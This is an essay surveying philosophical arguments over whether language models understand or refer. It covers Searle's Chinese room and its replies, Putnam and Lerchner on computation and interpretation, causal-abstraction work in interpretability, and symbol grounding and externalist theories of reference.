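Searle replaces this computer with a network of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks a brain produces understanding through its biology, whereas the program copies only the pattern of firing.

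The man only works the valves, so it doesn't matter that he doesn't understand Chinese. The argument depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand, which is no more reliable than the intuition behind Leibniz's mill.

A thought experiment about gradual replacement tests Searle's view more directly. A patient's neurons fail one at a time, and surgeons replace each with a device that sends the same signals, so the patient's behaviour never changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zenon Pylyshyn used a case like this to suggest that Searle would have to say the patient would go on talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. The patient could never report the loss, because every later sentence would be the one the original brain would have produced. This consequence is awkward but not contradictory, so the thought experiment doesn't prove that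 the pattern of signals is enough for meaning.

### The other-minds reply

We judge from other people's behavior that they understand things, so perhaps we should judge a computer the same way. Searle replies that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thinks we can't be attributing only computation and output, because both can occur without understanding.

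That answer assumes the Chinese room argument has already established that computation and output can occur without understanding. It also leaves us without a test for unfamiliar cases. Searle says we attribute mental states to dogs and apes partly because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and partly because their bodies are made of the same kind of stuff as ours. But he allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds. If a Martian talked to us, we would have only its behaviour as evidence, because Searle gives no way to find out whether its chemistry could produce a mind.

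Searle's distinction between evidence and what it is evidence for is still a good one, and it helps explain why we can learn less about GPT-4 from a bar exam score than we can about a law graduate.

### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they object to Searle using it to establish a general principle about syntax. They illustrate the mistake with an argument about light.

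In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not enough for luminance. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays pitch dark.

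Maxwell was still right. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low for anyone to see them. The imaginary critic confused what people can see with what light is. Churchland and Churchland think Searle makes a similar mistake when he concludes that shuffling symbols doesn't produce meaning because he can't see how it could.

Searle answers that the two cases differ. Physicists could explain light because electromagnetic waves have physical effects. Zeros and ones, considered as symbols, have no physical effects to discover. The chips do have physical effects, but believers in strong AI can't appeal to the chips after saying that the hardware doesn't matter. He adds that the third premise is a logical truth, so no discovery could overturn it.

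If the premise is a logical truth, though, it means only that symbols have no meaning when considered apart from any meaning. A machine that manipulates them might still have meaningful states. The comparison with light also has a weakness, because Maxwell's supporters could point to measurable similarities between light and electromagnetic waves, including their speed, while nobody has a comparably successful theory of how computation produces meaning. The luminous room gives us a reason to distrust the intuition that the Chinese room contains no understanding, but no reason to think that it does contain understanding.

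### When the rulebook is a trained network

Searle extends his argument to neural networks, which seem very different from a man with a rulebook, by imagining a "Chinese gym". It is a hall full of English speakers who know no Chinese and each do the work of one or more parts of a network. Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron understands English either. They also calculate that a faithful copy of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. Copeland (1993), in *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, also argues that Searle's versions of the argument for neural networks are fallacious.

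Searle's better point is that one person can do everything a network does, one step at a time. Suppose the man receives a language model's weights and instructions for multiplying and adding. For every token, he would have to do about one multiplication and one addition per weight. With 100 billion weights and one operation a second, a single token would take him more than 6,000 years, and he still wouldn't learn any Chinese from it.

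Searle says that whatever meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of its programmers and users. Programmers wrote the rulebook in his Chinese room, but training sets a language model's weights, and its developers often don't know what particular activations stand for. If the model's symbols get their meaning from people, those people must be the users or the writers of the training text.

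Neural networks also differ from the rulebook in what they manipulate, and Chalmers argued in 1992 that this makes them less vulnerable to Searle's argument. In a program like Schank's, a symbol such as ELEPHANT is both what the program manipulates and what is meant to carry the content. It has no inner structure that matters, so a programmer could rename it APPLE throughout and the program would work just as well. Many neural networks instead compute on individual units, which nobody expects to mean anything, and an elephant corresponds to a pattern across many units. Similar things tend to have similar patterns, so if someone exchanged the patterns for "elephant" and "dog", the network would stop working properly.

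Chalmers therefore suggests limiting the third premise to say that syntax at one level is never sufficient for semantics *at the same level*. He thinks a limit like this is needed because neurons respond to signals without regard to what they mean, and yet brains have thoughts. The limited premise still counts against the symbol ELEPHANT having meaning, but it leaves open whether the patterns in a network do. Language models contain both arbitrary labels, in the form of token numbers, and patterns, in the form of activations across thousands of values.

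A defender of Searle would answer that a large pattern of meaningless numbers is still meaningless, and that the man has all these patterns on his scratch paper but they don't help him understand Chinese. The defender would add that the brain is not a counterexample, because it has biological powers as well as a formal pattern.

The patterns are also more arbitrary than Chalmers's example suggests. If an engineer reorders the units in a layer and rearranges their connections to match, the concepts get new patterns but the network gives the same outputs, much as a program does after ELEPHANT is renamed throughout. The patterns still relate to one another and to the input and output in the same way. Chalmers considers the idea that meaning comes from such relations, and calls it the most promising defence of the older symbolic programs. If it is correct, a network's advantage over those programs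 is its richer set of relations, not any meaning built into its patterns.

Robert Wright goes further in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* and argues that language models have ended Searle's argument because their vectors map words to meanings. His simplified example is a graph with lethality on one axis and speed on the other, where "rattlesnake" is at (8, 3), "scorpion" at (5, 2) and "tiger" at (10, 10). "Rattlesnake" is about 3.2 units from "scorpion" and 7.3 from "tiger". In a language model's much larger map, "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". Wright says Searle's rulebook has no such map, only rules for turning one string of symbols into another.

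But Searle allows the man any formal program, so the program can include the map, and the man still won't learn what a tiger is by reading the coordinates (10, 10). Wright's graph seems meaningful partly because he labelled the axes in English. Without those labels, the same three points could represent three towns.

A map of a whole vocabulary fits far fewer interpretations than three points do. But a defender of Searle can reply that narrowing down the interpretations is not the same as having a meaning. Wright anticipates the objection that the map only relates words to one another, and he points to models that can recognise an apple through a phone's camera. This is a version of the robot reply, so Searle would say that the camera only gives the man more numbers. Fodor's objection to Searle's answer would then apply again.

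Wright also disagrees with Searle about what understanding is. In the Nonzero essay, he proposes that it means processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. On that definition, to decide whether language models understand, we would have to compare them with brains, and what the man in the room knows would be irrelevant.

### What the room can tell us about a system we can inspect

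Searle specifies how well the rules work but not what they are. They might be an enormous table of questions with ready-made answers, or they might require the man to keep notes on each character in a story and update them whenever someone orders, refuses or eats a meal. He would be equally ignorant of Chinese in both cases, so we can't use his ignorance to determine whether a system is more like LOOK-UP or EQUATION.

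Searle accepts that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to think that it had a mind. He says that once we learned that a formal program produced this behavior, we would regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". But we already know that language models run on computers, so inspecting them can tell us something new only by revealing *which* calculations they do and what their internal states track.

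The AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt draw the opposite conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they agree with Searle that a program could pass as human in conversation without understanding, but they deny he has shown that no program could understand. They argue that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works. This is too optimistic about disputed cases, since seeing how a machine works helps only if we agree on what to look for.

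Searle was attacking the claim that a computer *must* think if it runs the right program. He says he has not tried to prove that computers can't think, and he calls it "up for grabs" whether something without a biological brain could. The room is good evidence that someone can carry out a program without acquiring the understanding that its answers suggest, but it can't show that a particular language model lacks understanding. Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, finds none of the attempted refutations convincing, but still thinks the dispute is mainly an empirical one about the limits of purely symbolic models.

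An investigator could find the note-keeping rules and change one note from "burned" to "eaten". If the room then answers that the man in the story had his dinner and probably paid for it, the note has some of the same effects as a person's belief about the hamburger. A defender of Searle could accept this but say that the note is about a hamburger only because the investigator interprets it that way, since someone else could interpret the same marks as chess moves. This objection gets no support from the man in the room not knowing Chinese, because it depends on whether a computation can have a meaning without an observer to assign one. Searle later argued that whether something is a computation at all also depends on an observer.

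## Whether computation depends on an observer

The "just mathematics" argument relies on the premise that a language model does arithmetic. Searle later argued that a machine does arithmetic only if someone interprets it as doing so. A chip contains voltages, and in his view they are ones and zeros only because people treat them that way. If he is right, meaning can't come from computation, because computation depends on interpretation by a mind that can already mean things.

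### The wall and the rock

Searle's 1990 paper *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from the usual definition of computation as the manipulation of symbols. Searle argues that physics can describe the voltage in a wire or the ink on a page, but no physical property makes two marks count as the same symbol. He concludes that people assign computations to physical things rather than discovering them there.

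John Searle's best-known example, which he repeated in a 1992 book, is the wall behind him. He argues that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the usual definition of computation, the wall is therefore running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any program that a brain runs.

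Searle didn't say how to find the pattern, but Hilary Putnam had already shown how to construct one. In 1988 he proved that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the morning sun might be at 10.0 °C at nine o'clock, then at 10.3, 10.7 and 11.2 °C over the next three minutes. If we define state A as "at 10.0 or 10.7 degrees" and state B as "at 10.3 or 11.2 degrees", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. With other definitions, the same three minutes would match a different automaton.

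Putnam assumed only that the object is never in exactly the same overall physical state twice, so its temperature doesn't have to rise steadily. He thought this assumption was true of anything exposed to changing light and gravity. He was attacking a theory he had once defended, that having a mind means implementing the right automaton. If rocks implement that automaton too, the theory implies that they have minds. By the same argument, a rock would also implement a single conversation with a language model, since the conversation is a finite series of states.

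### Lerchner's mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), published in March 2026, presents a new version of the argument. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind but doesn't claim to speak for the company. Readers downloaded the paper more than 28,000 times in about six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). The paper distinguishes physical processes from interpretation. A transistor settles at 5 volts for physical reasons, but treating 5 volts as the symbol "1" is a further step, which Lerchner calls alphabetization. Lerchner argues that only an agent with experiences and concepts, called the mapmaker, can take this step. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the chip, but the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol, so nothing happens in the computation.

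Lerchner also imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to read it, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages themselves determines which key to use.

Lerchner concludes that computation can't produce consciousness, because nothing counts as computation until a conscious mapmaker exists. Only part of this argument carries over to meaning. Lerchner says that a cluster of similar data points in a network is not a concept of red unless experiences of red hold it together, but that is a separate premise about concepts, and the voltage examples don't support it. Lerchner also concedes that a robot with sensors can link its internal symbols to things outside it, and so solve the part of the grounding problem that concerns reference. Someone could therefore agree with Lerchner about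 consciousness and still think that a machine's symbols refer to things.

Lerchner also argues that a symbol's content has no effect on what a computer does, since a logic gate would switch at the same voltage even if the symbol referred to nothing. This argument resembles Kim's problem about physical and mental causes, and it would apply to meaning as much as to experience. Neurons raise the same problem, but Lerchner answers that a brain's concepts are physical states of a living body and therefore have physical effects. The voltages in a chip are also physical states with effects, so Lerchner needs a further reason why they can't have content.

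The mapmaker argument also rests on a confusion between what is needed to describe something and what is needed for it to exist. People decide where a hill ends and a mountain begins, but the land had its shape before anyone mapped it. Similarly, people decide which voltages to call "1", but that decision doesn't change how the voltages in a finished chip depend on one another. If computation is this kind of dependence, it can exist without a mapmaker.

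### Getting the what-ifs right

The rock's temperatures don't depend on one another in the way the automaton's states do. Someone wrote the definitions of A and B after seeing the temperatures, and they cover only those temperatures. If a cloud had kept the rock at 10.1 degrees, the rock would have been in neither state. The automaton's rules cover every state it could be in. Similarly, a word processor has to be set up so that pressing "k" would put a "k" on the screen, even if nobody ever presses it. Nothing anyone could do to Searle's wall would count as pressing "k".

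Chalmers argued in 1996 that a physical system implements an automaton only if the system's corresponding states would change as the automaton's rules require, for every state and input the automaton could have. He also found that this condition is too weak by itself. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would satisfy it for every automaton without inputs, since the dial could stand for the starting state and the clock for the number of steps taken. He therefore also required the automaton's states to have several components, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system, with matching causal relations among the parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that Putnam and Searle had assumed states without parts and had put hardly any limits on the mapping between physical and computational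 states.

Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he thought the deeper problem would remain, because people would still decide which physical features count as symbols. He is right that some choice remains. Suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high when both inputs are high and low otherwise. If high voltage means 1, the gate computes AND. If high voltage means 0, it computes OR, because a 1 at either input now produces a 1 at the output. Both readings give the correct output for every combination of inputs. But no reading turns the gate into one that ignores an input, because the way its output voltage depends on its input voltages stays the same however observers label them.

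Lerchner's device seems to allow any reading because it always produces the same series of voltages. It has no inputs, so a reading can hardly be wrong about what the device would do in other circumstances. A language model responds differently to a vast number of inputs, and a reading of its activations has to fit its responses to all of them.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues make the condition precise by describing both the physical system and the program as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value, usually from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides one of these rules, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value, to see what else changes. Jamming a thermostat's needle at 10 degrees to see whether the boiler comes on is an intervention.

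The program matches the physical system if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the low-level system, such as a neural network, and H is the high-level one, such as an algorithm. L_i is the low-level system after an intervention i. Run gives the values of all the variables once a model has finished calculating. The function τ (tau) translates low-level values into high-level ones, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. So for every intervention that ω can translate, we must get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or apply the translated intervention to the algorithm and run that.

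*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't show where the low-level system represents each high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define a stricter relation, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and the groups don't overlap.

### A network that tests for equality

Their example comes from a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. Two circles next to two stars should get a "yes", and so should a circle and a square next to a star and a moon. Two circles next to a star and a moon should get a "no". People and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, while pigeons have not.

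A simple circuit can do the task in two stages. Its four inputs, A₁ to A₄, are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output, C, is 1 ("yes") if B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 ("no") otherwise.

The neural network has no equality tests in it. It only multiplies by fixed weights, adds, and applies max(0, n), which replaces negative numbers with zero. From inputs x₁ to x₄, the first layer computes:

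- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
- h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The second layer computes:

- g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
- g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂)
- g₄ = max(0, h₃ + h₄)

The output is y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄). The last two weights have to be negative for the answers to be right. An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

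If x₁ and x₂ are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise, exactly one of them is positive. So B₁ corresponds to the pair h₁ and h₂, and is 1 when both are 0. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

| | Normal run | After the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| h₁ to h₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | **1, 0**, 1, 0 |
| g₁ to g₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network's output | 0.01 ("no") | 0 ("yes") |
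| Circuit | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, C = 0 ("no") | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 ("yes") |

With inputs 1, 1, 1 and 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so "no" is correct. The intervention keeps these inputs but sets h₁ and h₂ to 1 and 0, the values they would have if the first two inputs were 1 and 0. This corresponds to setting B₁ to 0 in the circuit. The circuit then treats both pairs as different and outputs "yes", and so does the network.

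People couldn't choose the result in this example, even though they chose the names. If someone matched B₁ to h₁ and h₃ instead, the mapping would fail before any intervention. In the normal run, h₁ and h₃ are 0 and 1, so B₁ would be 0 even though the first two inputs are equal.

### When almost any network matches almost any algorithm

Trained networks rarely match a circuit this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task, researchers couldn't match the circuit's variables to separate groups of units. They found a match only after rotating the activations, which means describing them with new coordinates that are weighted sums of the old ones.

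Some freedom to do this seems reasonable, but too much gives strange results. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer directly from the four inputs. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can work that out from the other two values. The second pair matches if the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", or if the first pair differs and the answer is "no". If we allow this mapping, the second circuit implements the two-stage one. Changing B₁ alone then requires rewiring part of the second circuit, not just changing a value.

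Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations and the interventions copy in values that the network produces for other inputs. The proof also requires the network to be large enough and to meet a few technical conditions, one of which is that two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. The activations therefore identify the input, and a complicated enough mapping can use them to look up whatever result the algorithm requires. Putnam's proof relied on a similar fact, that the rock is never in the same state twice. But the mappings in the new proof also correctly predict what the network would do with other inputs or under such interventions, which is why Geiger and colleagues regard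 it as an even stronger argument that implementation is trivial.

Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible mappings on language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. In one text, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. The mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. But in another experiment, a mapping trained on some names worked badly on others.

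### Which mappings should count

The strictest proposal allows only mappings to groups of individual units, as in the equality network. This excludes the strangest mappings, but it also excludes most trained networks, which usually spread information across many units. Researchers more often allow rotations or other linear mappings, partly because later layers can easily use linearly stored information. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, the match under rotations improved roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. Some small networks also store sequences of symbols in a clearly nonlinear way.

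Even linear mappings can find an algorithm that a network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a "carry the one" variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. If the model has such a variable, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such interventions worked well with a linear mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the mapping had picked out, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They concluded that the mapping had combined two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and one that shifts the answer by ten. They also proved that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

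Researchers could instead weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Some philosophers would allow only natural mappings, but they would then have to say what makes a mapping natural. Others would allow only mappings that respect what a system's states represent. That rule may be sensible in cognitive science, but it doesn't help explain meaning in terms of computation, because we would have to know what the states mean before we could say what the system computes.

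Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, all these networks implement all these algorithms. To decide which implementations explain anything, they propose that a good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. The equality network, for example, is always right when its inputs are 0s and 1s. With inputs 0, 1, 0 and 200, both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes", but the output is 0.01, which means "no". The circuit therefore explains how the network handles 0s and 1s, but the network cannot recognise sameness in general.

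This is the best motivated of the restrictions, because people can't choose whether a mapping works on new inputs, even though they choose which inputs they care about. The definitions that made the rock an automaton for three minutes can't be used to predict anything about the fourth minute.

A mapping that passes this test still doesn't show what a network's states are about. Geiger and colleagues treat B₂ as being about whether two faces have the same expression, but they first assume that A₃ and A₄ represent faces. The circuit would work the same way if its inputs represented arrows or coins. The network doesn't need an observer to test for equality, but something other than its arithmetic has to connect its inputs to faces.

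## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to the world

The words in a language model's training text already have connections to the world, unlike the equality network's inputs, because the people who wrote "Napoleon" were writing about Napoleon. Sceptics think a model can't pick up these connections from text, but many philosophers of language think the model's words can inherit them.

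### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad called the sceptics' worry the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Millière and Buckner point out that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

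Harnad thought that someone who already knew another language might eventually make sense of the dictionary, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but that someone with no first language couldn't even start. Under his remedy, a basic stock of words has to be connected to the senses, and people can learn the rest from descriptions. For example, a person who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without having seen one.

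Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They distinguish form, which is anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation between form and communicative intent. This relation pairs expressions with what speakers can use them to get across. For example, "It's cold in here" can convey a wish that someone would shut the window. Understanding an utterance means working out the speaker's intent from the expression. Intents usually concern things outside language, such as windows, but training on text supplies only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

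Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. A may not notice for a while. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus won't be able to help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick.

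Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, gives two reasons to doubt that the bear example tests understanding. First, most people couldn't give useful advice about bears either, and we don't conclude that they fail to understand English. Second, if the octopus had also listened to two other islanders, C and D, who talk only about fighting off bears with sticks, it could help A without ever having seen a stick. Language models have learned from a great deal of text like C and D's messages.

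A sceptic can still say that the octopus would mean nothing by "stick" even if its advice saved A's life. Gubelmann treats this as a philosophical problem, separate from the engineering problem of a system that can't do some task. The objection also exposes a gap in Bender and Koller's argument. They define meaning as involving intents, but they don't say how much expressions can reveal about intents. People often answer "It's cold in here" with "I'll shut the window", so text contains plenty of evidence about what speakers want. The sceptic has to add that this evidence is only more text and that no amount of text can connect a word to a window, but Bender and Koller's definition doesn't support that claim about what fixes reference.

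The argument also applies only to training on form alone. Bender and Koller accepted that some data contains more than form, such as code paired with tests of what it should do. Post-training on answers that a program can check looks similar, so the argument applies most directly to base models.

### What the parrots paper claimed

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the term "stochastic parrot" in 2021, in a paper mainly about the risks of ever larger models, such as their energy use and the biases in their training text. They also claimed that the text a language model produces is not based on any intent to communicate, any model of the world or any model of what the reader is thinking. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* quotes their warning that people tend to "impute meaning where there is none".

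The claim about intent depends partly on what counts as an intention. Researchers can test the claim about a model of the world, because it concerns what happens inside the network, but the 2021 paper didn't test it.

Bender still holds this view. In a January 2026 article, she groups language models with image and video generators as "synthetic media generating machines" and describes the language models' output as "apparently coherent text".

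### Referring to someone you know nothing about

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded most philosophers to give up the view, then common, that a name refers to whoever fits the description a speaker associates with it. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) illustrate why with the example of Luke, a logic student. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel.

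Kripke explained such cases with a chain of past uses. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman, even if they can't tell him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, because their use of the name goes back to Feynman.

Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", the statement is false. Their word "beech" refers to beeches because they leave it to experts to say which trees those are. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets would have believed the same things about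 what they called "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind is called externalism.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models by comparing Luke with a colony of ants. If the ants happen to crawl into the shape of the sentence about Peano, they haven't said anything about him, because nothing connects their pattern to him. But if a model learns from the text that Luke read and then produces the same sentence, its word "Peano" came from people whose own uses go back to Peano. The form that the model receives therefore has a history, which the sceptic leaves out in saying that a model receives only form. That history counts towards reference even if neither Luke nor the model knows it.

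This doesn't prove that the model's word refers. Mandelkern and Linzen say that depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community, and they aren't convinced by any of the obvious arguments that it doesn't. In one of their thought experiments, Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most of us would say that he can refer to the mathematician Peano. But Izzy is human and wants to get out, so we may be crediting him with intentions that a model lacks.

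Baggio and Murphy object that externalism covers only a narrow class of words. "I" refers to whoever is speaking and "here" to wherever the speaker is, rather than through a chain that goes back to one person or place. When a model writes "I", we can't tell from the word's history whether it refers to the weights, the program running on a particular chip, or a character in the conversation.

If the externalists are right, the sceptics were wrong to deny that a model's words can refer, but they could still be right that the model doesn't understand. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so a model could do the same and still understand nothing about Peano.

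### The argument from missing intentions

In Kripke's chains, each person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to a pet aardvark wouldn't be using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very easy to have, since small children manage to refer. The two leave open whether language models can have it.

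Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that they can't, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models can't plausibly have those attitudes.
3. Therefore, their outputs have no literal meaning.

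To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that a woman called Sita sees a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and assumes that she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, rather than the object or her listeners' assumption.

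The second case concerns which language someone is speaking. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and can be about a car in British English. Sita's intention determines which set of conventions she is following. But if she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, she has no reason to expect anyone to take "boot" to mean part of a car, so she can't properly use it that way. Intention is therefore necessary for meaning but not sufficient.

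Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from these cases. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves, and people could have adopted any of infinitely many conventions for using them. To use a word with its English meaning, a speaker has to connect it to the English convention, which requires beliefs about what the word means and an intention to express something with it. These beliefs and intentions can be implicit. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions, as long as either her concept of the animal or her concept of the sports equipment explains why she said "bat".

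They give several reasons for the second premise. Tokens often don't match meaningful units such as words. The same kind of network can process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in its vectors identifies which. A language model is trained to predict tokens, so any beliefs it has are about tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about subway lines and stations, whereas a model, they say, stores only which tokens tend to occur together. They also claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

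The last claim is true only before the first layer, since attention then adds context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that these vectors, though different, can still be interpreted in many ways.

But by their own account, Sita has an implicit intention because an internal state that stands for bats explains what she says. A model meets much the same condition if it has a state that stands for the animal and that state makes it write "bat". Whether any model meets it is partly an empirical question, and we can't answer it just by describing how training works.

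### Why deference may not be enough

An externalist might say that the model doesn't need to settle what its words mean, because it defers to the people it learned them from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reject this use of it. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, which shows that hearing a name and then producing it isn't enough for deference. A general intention to speak as others do wouldn't be enough either, because the community uses "bat" for both the animal and the club, and following that practice doesn't determine which one a speaker means on a given occasion.

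They raise a related objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who propose that a name used by a system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received in training. A model has learned the name "Muhammad" from text about many people, perhaps most often about a famous boxer. If it later tells a different Muhammad his credit score, the theory implies that it is talking about the boxer. This is a problem if we look only at training, but the model presumably took the name from the customer's file or from messages in the same conversation. The name could then refer to the customer under a causal theory that traces each use to its own source.

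Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a language model's outputs can be useful even if they mean nothing, because we pretend that a competent speaker produced them. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "A bat is a mammal that can fly." We take "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading makes the answer relevant and likely to teach us something. They call this "ersatz" meaning, the same kind we might give to a sentence that an ant traced in the sand.

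That explains how we choose an interpretation, but not why interpreting the output as English so often gives us true beliefs, when interpreting ant trails as English wouldn't. The explanation must involve the people who wrote the training text, who used "bat" for bats and knew some facts about them. People who think the output inherits its meaning appeal to the same connection to these writers.

### What could take the place of an intention

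Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words can still refer. He thinks the purpose of Kripke's condition is to make sure that later uses of a name continue earlier ones. A person needs an intention for this only when they first learn the name. After that, they don't need to intend anything about its reference each time they use it, as long as they don't decide to use it for something else. A system without intentions can't make that decision. Koch argues that a model's design replaces the first intention, because developers build language models to use words as they are used in the training text.

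Design probably does not guarantee this. Training text contains mistakes, jokes and uses of "Napoleon" for things other than the emperor, and a model learns from all of it. Reference can also shift without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding. Gareth Evans therefore proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Koch argues that models can also satisfy accounts like Evans's. A model's "Madagascar" would then refer to the island, since the island is the source of nearly all the information about Madagascar in modern text. But Evans was writing about what people believe, so Koch has to adapt the account to a system that has no beliefs.

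*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but says the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls Koch's appeal to causal theories needlessly controversial. Koch has since defended this appeal against an alternative based on J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words.

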